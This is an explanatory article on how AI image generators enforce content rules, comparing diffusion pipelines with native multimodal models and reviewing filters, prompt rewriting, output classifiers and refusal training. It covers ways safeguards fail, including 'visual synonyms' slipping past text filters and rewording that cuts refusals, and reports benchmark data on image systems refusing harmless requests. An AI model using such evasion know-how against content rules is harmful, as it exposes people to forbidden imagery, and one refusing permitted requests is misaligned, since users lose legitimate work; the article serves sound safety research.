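# Safeguards for AI image generation: from separate diffusion models to native multimodal models

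## How does a request become a picture in a diffusion system and in a native multimodal model?

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written request, and often from uploaded pictures as well. The companies that run these generators have content rules. Google's rules cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous instructions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) also lists sexual deepfakes. A safeguard is anything that enforces such rules, either by stopping the generator from making a forbidden picture or by withholding the finished picture from the user.

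For several years, most leading image generators were diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Because it outputs only pictures, it cannot refuse a request in words, so developers put separate components around it to screen or change the prompt, or to screen the result (pipeline safeguards). Since 2025, several leading systems have produced pictures with a native multimodal model, which research papers usually call a "unified multimodal model". This is a network that handles text and images together and can output both. Developers can train the model itself to refuse or redirect requests that break the rules (policy training).

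How much that difference matters depends on the path a request takes through each design. One harmless request, "a doctor at work", is enough to illustrate both paths.

### The diffusion route

When ChatGPT used DALL·E 3, a diffusion model from OpenAI, to draw pictures, the chat model handled the user's request first. If a user typed "a doctor at work", the chat model would expand it into a fuller prompt, perhaps a doctor in a white coat reading a chart beside a hospital bed. This step is called prompt rewriting. The chat model then passed the new prompt to DALL·E 3 through a tool call, a structured message that starts another program. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) mentions in a footnote that some prompts never led to a tool call.

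Next, a text encoder turns the rewritten prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the diffusion model works from those numbers. It starts with random noise, usually in a compressed representation of the picture rather than in pixels. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the picture. In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) write this estimate as ε(zₜ | c, t), where zₜ is the noisy picture at step t and c is the encoded prompt. The program subtracts part of the estimated noise, feeds the slightly cleaner picture back in, and repeats. The developer trained the network by adding known amounts of noise to real captioned pictures and correcting the network's estimates of that noise.

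Every step works on the whole picture at once. In the early steps, the coat is a pale smear. Later, it has a collar with a stethoscope around it.

Microsoft's current generator still works this way. Its *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (September 2026) describes a model that "progressively transforms random noise into a coherent image". The model's training uses flow matching, a variant in which the network learns a continuous path from noise to real images.

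In the older ChatGPT arrangement, one model wrote the prompt and another drew the picture from it. The newsletter Interconnects points out that this split made faults hard to trace. In its example, a user asks for no elephants and gets a picture with elephants. The chat model may have understood the request but still written a prompt containing the word "elephant", which the diffusion model then drew. The split also made violations of the content rules hard to trace.

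### The native route

Language models generate text by predicting one token, a short piece of text, at a time. Autoregressive image generation applies the same method to pictures. A separate network first learns to compress a picture into a grid of codes, each chosen from a fixed list. Reading a 32 by 32 grid row by row gives a sequence of 1,024 codes, which serve as image tokens. One network can then learn to continue a sequence that contains both text and image tokens.

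Given "a doctor at work", the network picks a first image token, then a second that suits both the text and the first, and so on to the end. In symbols, the probability of a whole picture x made of n tokens is

p(x | text) = p(x₁ | text) · p(x₂ | text, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | text, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one prediction. If the tokens so far depict the upper half of a stethoscope, the next factors put high probability on tokens that complete it. When the sequence is finished, a decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

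Autoregressive image generation is older than the recent products. The first DALL·E, in 2021, and Google's Parti were both autoregressive; DALL·E became a diffusion model with its second version. Shakibania and colleagues say the early autoregressive models fell behind because forcing a picture into a fixed list of codes lost detail, and because the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the sequence length. Larger models and better designs have since closed much of the gap. One variant, VAR, predicts a coarse version of the picture first, then finer ones, instead of working row by row.

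The order in which a model builds an image affects how one can intervene partway through. Halfway through generation, a diffusion model has a blurred version of the entire scene, while a row-by-row model has finished the top of the picture and not yet started the bottom. Shakibania and colleagues argue that, because of this difference, techniques for steering diffusion models cannot be applied unchanged to row-by-row models.

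Both designs must also fill in whatever the request leaves out. "A doctor at work", for example, doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour. OpenAI tested this with prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". It reports that men made up 86% of the individuals drawn by DALL·E 3 and 79% of those drawn by GPT-4o's newer native generator. Over 20 repetitions of the same prompt, DALL·E 3 varied the sex at least once for 35% of prompts, and the native generator did so for 46%. The change of architecture may not be the cause of these differences, since the training differed too.

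### Where a safeguard can act

Either route offers five places to intervene.

| Point on the route | Diffusion system | Native multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer filters out unwanted pictures | The developer filters text and pictures together |
| Prompt | Filters check the text and any uploaded picture; a language model can rewrite the text | Filters do the same; the model can also draw on the earlier conversation |
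| Decision to start an image | Lies with a chat model in front, if there is one | Lies with a model that has had policy training |
| Generation | The developer alters the network or steers the removal of noise | The developer alters the network or steers the choice of tokens |
| Finished image | A classifier or monitor checks the picture before the user gets it | The same |

Prompt blocking stops a request at the second point, and output blocking withholds a picture at the last point. Concept erasure changes the generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, such as nudity.

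In both designs, the first safeguard is filtering the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the developers removed pornographic and violent material, and anything that breaks the laws on child sexual abuse material, from the training data for Gemini 3 Pro, the model underneath Google's image generator of late 2025. Filtering has a drawback for a model that must also understand pictures, because a model trained without examples of forbidden material may be worse at recognising it.

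The difference in the third row is smaller than it looks. A bare diffusion model turns text into a picture, with no point at which it can decline. But DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT had a language model in front of it, and that model could decline to call the image generator. A native design could add a single network trained both to refuse and to draw, though commercial products may or may not be built that way.

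### How native is "native"?

Many systems mix the two designs. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sorts unified models into three groups. Autoregressive models produce text and image tokens one after another. Diffusion-style models refine both kinds of token over several passes, in any order. Hybrids write text token by token and make images by diffusion.

In a hybrid system, the language model might determine nearly everything about the doctor, the coat and the room, leaving the diffusion part to sharpen edges and texture. Or it might produce only a loose summary, from which the diffusion part composes the scene. The language model is then little more than a very good text encoder, and the system resembles the older pipeline. The term "native" covers both cases, so it is a matter of degree. This matters for safety because policy training of the language model can only shape what that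 model controls.

OpenAI's systems show how hard it is to place a product on that scale. In a March 2025 addendum, OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasted it with DALL·E on this point. OpenAI had trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so it learned how pictures relate to words and to each other. But according to the same addendum, the chat model starts the generator through a tool call, as it did with DALL·E 3, and the chat model's refusal to make that call is the first safeguard.

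There are also hints that GPT-4o uses a diffusion stage. OpenAI's *Vi presenterer 4o-bildegenerering* (2025), the Norwegian edition of the launch post, includes the prompt for a demonstration picture of a woman at a whiteboard. In the prompt, she weighs up "one big autoregressive transformer" and then draws a diagram: "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". This is demo text, not a specification, but it probably wasn't written arbitrarily. Interconnects reported a similar design as the best guess at the time, in which an autoregressive pass first lays down the picture in patches from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then starts from that rough picture instead of from random noise. Because the architecture is unpublished, *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), an outside benchmark study, proposed a classification method to work out which kind of decoder GPT-4o has.

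Two later OpenAI documents read even more like descriptions of two components, though neither discloses an architecture. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes checks that run before a request "is sent to the image generation model". That release also added a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, keeps the "sent to" wording and gives the image models their own names, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare.

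One test in the September card suggests that the image model is more than a renderer. OpenAI took exams meant for language models, asked the image model to draw a picture containing its working and its answer, and graded the answer in the picture. The test only makes sense if the image model might be able to reason. The test doesn't show whether the image model shares a network with the chat model, and a tool call would be compatible with either arrangement.

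Google's documents don't explain how its native image models make pictures. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3 Pro Image in a series of "natively multimodal" models and, for its architecture, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. That card describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. But Gemini 3 Pro takes in text, images, audio and video and outputs only text, and the card doesn't cover how the image version makes pixels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) adds a little detail, describing text and image output as both "generated in the response". *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, a news item about the same model under its nickname, lists an "undisclosed rendering model" alongside the transformer.

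Token counts also don't show how a model generates images. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* counts an input image as 1,120 tokens and varies the count for an output image with its resolution. That fits autoregressive generation, but the tokens could equally be a billing unit. The label "natively multimodal" doesn't show it either, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) applies it to a model that outputs only text.

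xAI was more forthcoming, and earlier. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) introduced Aurora, an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network that learned to predict the next token from interleaved text and images. The company has since moved on to a newer product, Grok Imagine, and its announcement of Aurora now carries a banner for the newer system with no word on how that one works.

Outsiders can inspect the designs of open-weight models because their developers publish the trained networks. These designs vary. Chameleon, from Meta, interleaves text and image tokens in one transformer and needed expensive training from scratch. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro starts from an existing language model and encodes images one way for understanding them and another for producing them. Liquid adds image tokens to the vocabulary of an existing language model and keeps a single network for everything.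 Emu3 extends next-token prediction to video. Lee and colleagues count Show-o2 among the hybrids, and their list of open unified models also includes BAGEL. Much of the research on native safeguards uses these open-weight models, so its results apply to ChatGPT or Gemini only as far as the designs are alike, which outsiders cannot check.

### Measuring a safeguard

A refusal is any response that declines to produce the requested picture. Lee and colleagues separate system-level refusals, where the surrounding system returns a block or an error, from model-level refusals, which the model itself writes. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here "breaks the rules" and "allowed".

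In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 100 break the rules and 900 do not. A classifier flags 120 requests, of which 90 break the rules and 30 are harmless.

- Recall is the share of truly violating items that it catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- Over-refusal is the refusal of requests that the rules allow. If every flag leads to a block, the rate is 30 of 900, or about 3.3%.

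Raising a classifier's recall usually lowers its precision. At the extreme, a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. OpenAI deliberately favored recall in the classifier that looks for realistic children in uploaded photographs, tuning it to label doubtful cases "child". According to OpenAI's addendum, it found 97% of the children, and one in five of its "child" labels was wrong.

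Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of 1,000 requests break the rules, the same classifier still catches 90% of them, which is 9, and still flags one in thirty harmless requests, which is now 33. Its precision drops from 75% to 21%.

Developers mostly test on prompts written to cause trouble, which produce many violations. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, a grader judged that 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and the monitor that checks finished pictures caught 598 of them, a recall of 87.3%. OpenAI cautions that these prompts do not reflect what users generally ask for. The recall figure could still apply to ordinary use if the violations there are similar, but a precision figure from such a test would not, because most ordinary requests, such as one for a picture of a doctor at work, are harmless.

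## How is a standalone diffusion model kept within policy?

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 with safeguards at every stage from training data to finished picture. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists filtered training data, refusals by ChatGPT, prompt classifiers, blocklists, prompt rewriting, and image classifiers. Each safeguard receives different information and so makes different mistakes. DALL·E 3 is now outdated, but the same is true of similar filters in newer systems.

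### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's first safeguard was to remove the most explicit pictures from the training data, namely graphic sex, graphic violence and some hate symbols. To do this, it extended the method it had used for its previous model, DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that earlier method.

For that earlier filter, OpenAI defined each forbidden category and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples. It trained a classifier on them, then improved it by active learning, in which people label only the pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong. To reduce false alarms, they labeled pictures that the classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, they took violations that it tended to overlook and searched the unlabeled collection for similar pictures. OpenAI then ran the finished classifier on hundreds of millions of captioned images.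 It set a threshold that favored recall over precision because it expected that teaching a model more later would be much easier than making it forget something.

That choice led the filter to remove about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule. It also removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6%. To test the effect on a generator, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material when asked for it. But given the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered copy drew some women but more men. OpenAI suspected that the filter removed pictures of women more often because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also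 be biased.

Its remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A second classifier estimated how likely each picture was to have come from the unfiltered collection instead of the filtered one, and the weight was the ratio of the two probabilities:

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A picture with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" returned to within about 1% of their unfiltered values. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, partly to restore more pictures of women to the data.

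A training filter checks pictures one at a time, before any user makes a request. It cannot account for what the trained model will make by combining the pictures that remain. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight diffusion model, was trained on riskier data. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that this data includes adult material and is unsuitable for products unless developers add further safeguards.

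### Refusals, prompt classifiers and blocklists

ChatGPT could refuse a user's request by declining to write a prompt for DALL·E 3. Unlike a simple word filter, it could consider the context of the conversation. Its existing safeguards on sensitive topics already led to some refusals, and after the early trials OpenAI added refusals for public figures and the styles of living artists. But ChatGPT had to decide before the image was made, so it could only predict what DALL·E 3 would draw.

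OpenAI also ran text classifiers, including its Moderation API, over the messages between ChatGPT and the user. If a classifier flagged a message as breaking the usage policy, the system refused the request. These classifiers can take the meaning of a whole message into account, but like ChatGPT, they have no image to check.

Blocklists are a cruder safeguard. They hold forbidden terms, which OpenAI collected from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and early users' results. Checking a prompt against a list takes little compute, and anyone who has the list can work out exactly what it will block. But a list can't take context into account, and it goes out of date, so OpenAI planned to keep updating its list of living artists. A simple list can also miss a misspelled name, which prompt rewriting could catch.

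### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting changed the request, whereas the previous safeguards could only block it or let it through. ChatGPT already expanded short requests to get better pictures, and OpenAI used the same step to make prompts follow its rules.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduced the instructions that ChatGPT apparently followed. OpenAI had not confirmed them, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, so they were probably real. They required ChatGPT to translate the request into English and describe every part of the picture in a paragraph of more than three sentences. If the user named an artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, it had to replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium.

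The instructions told ChatGPT to replace public figures with generic descriptions that kept only gender and physique; a president, for example, became a "politician". This applied even if the user misspelled the name or asked for no changes, but a name that would appear only as lettering in the picture could stay. Another rule told ChatGPT not to draw public figures at all and to suggest other ideas, so it could apparently either refuse the same request or quietly change it. The instructions also covered the descent and gender of the people in a picture, which is as much about who gets depicted as about safety.

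The system card gives examples of these substitutions, which remove the person's likeness but keep most of the scene. One test prompt described Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. The rewritten prompt kept the beach and the ukulele but replaced him with "a political leader". Another prompt, for LeBron James as a jockey, was rewritten to describe a professional basketball player as a jockey.

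Developers who used DALL·E 3 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could read the rewritten prompts. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a language model first revised the prompt to improve quality and add safety guidance. A content filter then checked the prompt and, where applicable, the picture. If the filter blocked the request, the developer received the category and severity. Otherwise the response included the new prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". In Microsoft's example, the revision of "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Developers couldn't turn the rewriting off, and because a language model's output varies, the same request could produce a different revision each time.

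A rewriter has to infer which details matter to the user, and early versions sometimes got this wrong. In one example from OpenAI, ChatGPT rewrote a prompt about a kingdom of tiny potato kings to include a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Small changes to a prompt can also have wide effects. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, both the man and the blurred scenery behind him changed.

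Removing a name from the prompt does not always keep the person out of the image. The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew recognizable public figures in response to phrases as vague as "a famous pop-star". The rewriter can't prevent this just by removing names, because the image model itself links such phrases to particular faces.

### Why words are a poor proxy for pictures

ChatGPT's refusals, the prompt classifiers, the blocklists and the rewriting all worked on text, while the rules were about pictures. OpenAI's adversarial testers found that harmless words, which OpenAI calls "visual synonyms", can describe content that the filters target. A text filter can miss these because it checks only the meaning of a phrase or the words in it, and things with very different meanings can look much the same when a diffusion model draws them. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness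 of input classifiers and that a system needs several layers of safeguards.

The mismatch can also be unintentional. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced a suggestive picture when asked for someone enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park. OpenAI saw this with both sexes, but particularly with women. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) independently reports that Stable Diffusion, tested on 4,703 prompts from real users, produced inappropriate pictures even for prompts that seemed harmless. Even a text filter that spots every bad intention can't catch these violations, because the users didn't ask for them.

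A prompt that looks unsafe can also produce a safe picture. When OpenAI began training a classifier for finished pictures, it labelled a training picture "unsafe" if a text classifier flagged its prompt. Flagged prompts produced safe pictures often enough that the wrong labels harmed the new classifier. A system that relied on the text classifier alone would have blocked those safe pictures.

### Checking the finished picture

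The last safeguard checked the generated image itself, so the prompt's wording no longer mattered. OpenAI built its classifier for "racy" images, meaning nudity and sexual content, on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained a small network to turn the image's embedding into a safety score.

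Most of the work went into the training data. To correct the bad labels, OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores raw images for raciness. The service's yes-or-no classifications were unreliable, so OpenAI's staff checked 1,024 images from across the range of scores by hand and chose their own cut-off.

Some pictures were harmless except for one small area. To train the classifier to detect such areas, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and covered a fifth of each with a racy picture. The classifier might have learned only to detect pasting, so OpenAI also made copies with a harmless picture pasted into the same spot. CLIP had been processing only the center of each image, so OpenAI had the classifier score three overlapping crops and used the worst score.

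OpenAI reports how each change affected the results. The "alpha" set is named after the early user trial, and the hard set is 64 racy pictures, many with only a small offensive area.

| Version of the classifier | Recall on alpha set | Recall on hard set | Harmless pictures flagged in a third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
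| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted patches | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The baseline caught one of the 64 hard pictures, and the final version caught 50. The biggest single gain on that set came from cleaning the labels, which suggests that the text-based labels had done a lot of damage. The final classifier still flagged about one in ten harmless pictures in the third set. That rate would block many harmless pictures in ordinary use, but OpenAI does not explain how it chose the set, so the rate for everyday requests could be much lower.

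An image classifier receives the picture without the conversation, so it can't take into account who asked for the picture, why they want it, or whether the person shown agreed to it.

OpenAI also used the racy classifier to repair pictures, not just to block them. When it flagged a picture, the system sent the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special marker, and the classifier then steered the removal of noise. OpenAI based this on a technique called classifier guidance. In its standard form, with the notation for noise estimates used earlier, each step replaces the ordinary estimate with

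ε̂ = ε(zₜ | c, t) − s · σₜ · ∇ log p(acceptable | zₜ)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the half-finished picture zₜ is acceptable, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. σₜ is the noise level, and s scales each change. Many small changes move the result away from what the classifier would flag, while the prompt still determines most of the scene. On a set of harmless but risky prompts, like the one about the picnic, the share of racy or borderline results fell to 0.7%. OpenAI was still adjusting its thresholds, since changing the picture too strongly lowers its quality.

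OpenAI took 500 prompts from the early trial that were likely to produce public figures and ran them through the release version. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included a classifier for public figures, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without one. The image component therefore stopped about 44% of the requests that got past ChatGPT. This figure doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the blocked requests would have produced a public figure.

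### Stable Diffusion's fixed list

Stable Diffusion's checker also uses CLIP, but it compares each picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts. Each concept is an embedding that someone computed in advance. Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* contains the whole procedure. The program turns the picture into an embedding v and measures its cosine similarity to each concept embedding cᵢ:

cos(v, cᵢ) = (v · cᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

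The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. There are 17 concepts, each with its own threshold tᵢ, and the program flags the picture if for any of them

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

The adjustment a is normally zero, but it rises to 0.01 if a picture matches any of three further "special care" concepts. This makes all 17 thresholds slightly stricter, though a special care match alone does not block the picture. For example, a picture that scores 0.195 against a concept with a threshold of 0.20 normally passes. If it also matches a special care concept, the threshold drops to 0.19 and the program replaces the picture with a black rectangle.

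The developers published the filter's full rule but not the concepts it checks for. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face user natolambert explained that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, and that they set the thresholds by hand. *DiffGuard* (2024) points out that users get the 17 lists of numbers without labels. An outsider can therefore reproduce any decision exactly but can't tell which concept caused it.

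The list also limits what the checker can find. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *UnsafeBench* on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures covering 11 categories of unsafe content, but could score it on only one category, sexual content. The checker was built for AI-generated pictures, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier, was lower on those (0.727) than on real ones (0.833).

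Qu and colleagues traced part of this drop, which other classifiers shared, to two common features of AI-generated pictures: a painted look and a grid layout of several small images. They tested this by turning realistic unsafe pictures into oil paintings and grids. The accuracy of three other classifiers generally fell as the effect got stronger.

A more capable classifier can cover more categories but still do poorly on some of them. OpenAI's GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, covered all 11 categories with an overall F1 score of 0.709, but scored only 0.423 on hateful images. Checking 1,000 images also took about 50 minutes and $20, a serious obstacle in 2024. Some of the errors may be in the labels, since the human annotators agreed only moderately about what was unsafe.

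False alarms were a problem for Stable Diffusion's checker as well. *Safe Latent Diffusion* did not use it in its experiments because the checker's false positive rate was too high for that purpose, though the paper considered it suitable for warning users.

### Testing with harmless and harmful prompts

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure how much harm such safeguards stop and how much legitimate use they block. They started from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, Gemini instead wrote new prompts from instructions. One harmless example asks for a scene from a stage production of Macbeth, with a bloody dagger.

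Gemini then removed the harmful prompts. The researchers checked 100 prompts per category by hand, and in every category over 92% of those Gemini had passed as harmless were harmless. Next, they ran the prompts through Chameleon, Meta's open-weight native model, and kept those it refused often enough. The test used 1,800 of the remaining prompts, 200 in each of nine categories. Gemini also rewrote these into harmful versions, of which 1,785 remained after filtering. In a hand-checked sample of 200 harmful versions, 4.5% were actually safe.

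The researchers tested DALL·E 3 through its developer API and through ChatGPT. They also tested Google's Imagen 3, Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1-Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the CLIP-based checker switched on. They counted an error message, a written refusal, a blacked-out picture or a flag from the checker as a refusal. If a system produced a picture instead, three vision-language models voted on whether it was harmful. The last column below counts refusals and harmless pictures together.

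| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones. Across systems and categories, the rank correlation between safety and refusal of harmless prompts was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The trade-off was worse for some systems than others. FLUX1.1-Pro refused nearly twice as many harmless prompts as DALL·E 3's API and still stopped slightly fewer harmful ones. ChatGPT refused 19 more per 100 harmful prompts than the API did, but also 33 more per 100 harmless ones.

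These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that were likely to trigger refusals. They also tested the ChatGPT version by hand on only 100 prompts per category, and set FLUX1.1-Pro to its lowest safety tolerance, which is its strictest setting. For DALL·E 3, they added an instruction not to rewrite the prompts. That may not have worked completely, because the instructions that The Decoder printed required ChatGPT to remove public figures' names even when the user asked for no changes.

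Results differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. These differences reflect what each safeguard bases its decisions on. The table lists refusals of harmless prompts first and refusals of harmful prompts second.

| Category | DALL·E 3, API | FLUX1.1-Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 15.0% / 53.5% | 86.5% / 97.0% | 1.5% / 1.5% |
| Sexual content | 34.0% / 98.5% | 62.0% / 99.5% | 7.5% / 16.5% |
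| Privacy of individuals | 7.5% / 55.0% | 14.5% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Copyright | 5.5% / 34.5% | 3.0% / 11.5% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Illegal activities | 42.5% / 48.7% | 72.5% / 58.4% | 1.5% / 0.0% |

According to Cheng and colleagues, FLUX1.1-Pro relies on a checker that examines the finished picture. The checker blocked almost all harmful requests for violence, but also most of the harmless ones, presumably because stage blood looks like real blood in a picture. It did poorly on privacy because a picture of someone's personal record can look ordinary, and only the prompt shows whether the person is real or fictional.

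DALL·E 3's API combined a text filter based on a language model with an image filter, and it separated harmful from harmless privacy requests far better. Imagen 3 also had text and image filters. It was stricter than DALL·E 3's API about sexual content, refusing 68.0% of the harmless prompts, and it refused more of the harmful privacy requests than FLUX1.1-Pro did. The researchers suspect that the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 had the same filters as the API with stricter settings. That version barely distinguished harmless from harmful requests about individuals' privacy, refusing 88% of the harmless ones and 93% of the harmful ones.

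Stable Diffusion rarely refuses harmful prompts because it checks for only a short list of concepts, most of them sexual. Even for sexual content, it refused only 16.5% of harmful prompts. Across all categories, about four in five harmful prompts produced a harmful image.

Among requests about illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro and the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 both refused more harmless ones than harmful ones. In one pair, a video game scene about drug smuggling was refused, while a realistic scene of smugglers at work was allowed. Cheng and colleagues suspect a critical flaw in the refusal mechanisms. For FLUX1.1-Pro, a simpler explanation may be that the words "video game" make a request harmless without making the picture look any more innocent.

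Refusing a prompt that the benchmark labels harmless isn't always an error. For example, the benchmark treats educational use of copyrighted characters as acceptable, but a company might reasonably forbid it.

### Does rewriting reduce needless refusals?

If filters react to alarming words, rewording harmless requests might keep them from being blocked. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the harmless prompts about sexual content and illegal activities. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the prompts while preserving the meaning and the sensitive terms as far as possible, and people judged whether the rewrites kept the meaning.

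| Category | Meaning preserved | Imagen 3 refusals | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) refusals | FLUX1.1-Pro refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Refusals fell everywhere, in some cases almost to zero. But more than half of the rewritten prompts about illegal activities no longer meant what the user had asked for, so many of the extra images would have been wrong. Gemini either added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which generally kept the meaning, or replaced a sensitive term with a vague one, which often lost it.

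FLUX1.1-Pro still refused over 40% of requests in both categories. We would expect this from a checker that examines the generated images, since rewording a prompt helps evade such a checker only if the new wording changes the image.

All of the tested generators now have successors. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4, 2026, and directs developers to OpenAI's newer GPT-image models. Providers still differ greatly in how often they return no image. On the stereotype-related prompts of *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

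## How is a native model trained to refuse, and does the refusal reach the picture?

Developers usually teach a native model to refuse by training it on examples of what to write before it starts to draw. Experiments on small open-weight models suggest that this training often doesn't change what the model is able to draw.

### Training the choice between words and a picture

DeepSeek's Janus-Pro produces text tokens and image tokens in a single sequence. One special token marks the start of an image, and another ends the reply. The model goes on to produce a picture if it picks the start-of-image token, but the user gets only text if it ends the reply first. A refusal therefore depends on the tokens the model picks before it generates any of the picture.

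*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro to make this choice, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, collected 110 prompts that asked for feet, some written by hand and some by ChatGPT, and included tricks such as deliberate misspellings. The training reply to each was "I cannot generate images of harmful content", followed by the token that ends the reply. To stop the model from learning to refuse everything, the researchers added 110 ordinary prompts from a public dataset. For these, the reply agreed to the request, repeated it and finished with the start-of-image token.

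The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the output they want. For a request x and a target reply made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the training program reduces the loss

L = − [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the target reply. Suppose the model at first gives the opening token of the refusal a probability of 0.01 for "a foot". That token adds about 4.6 to the loss. Each update adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and once the probability reaches 0.9, the same token adds about 0.1.

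Aerni and colleagues trained on their 220 examples eight times in batches of 32, for about 55 updates. They changed only the language model at the core of Janus-Pro, not the parts that encode and decode pictures.

These examples contain no images. Even the replies that comply with a request stop at the token that opens an image. The training therefore rewards the right decision about whether to draw, and any change in the images is a side effect.

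The method also requires a model that can respond to an image request without generating an image. Harmon, another open-weight native model, always outputs an image in its image mode, so the researchers couldn't train it to refuse this way.

Many multimodal models get most of their refusals from the language model inside them. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that developers routinely train language models on unsafe text, but unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect, so models that also take in pictures or video usually get little safety training of their own.

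The refusals a native model inherits from its language model can also weaken. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.981 out of 1 for safety on requests for harmful text. Two native models built from it, BAGEL and Tar-7B, scored 0.514 and 0.660. The requests involved no pictures, so trouble understanding pictures can't explain the drop. Tar-7B occasionally produced image-related tokens in reply to text-only tasks, which hints that learning to generate images had disturbed how it picks its next token.

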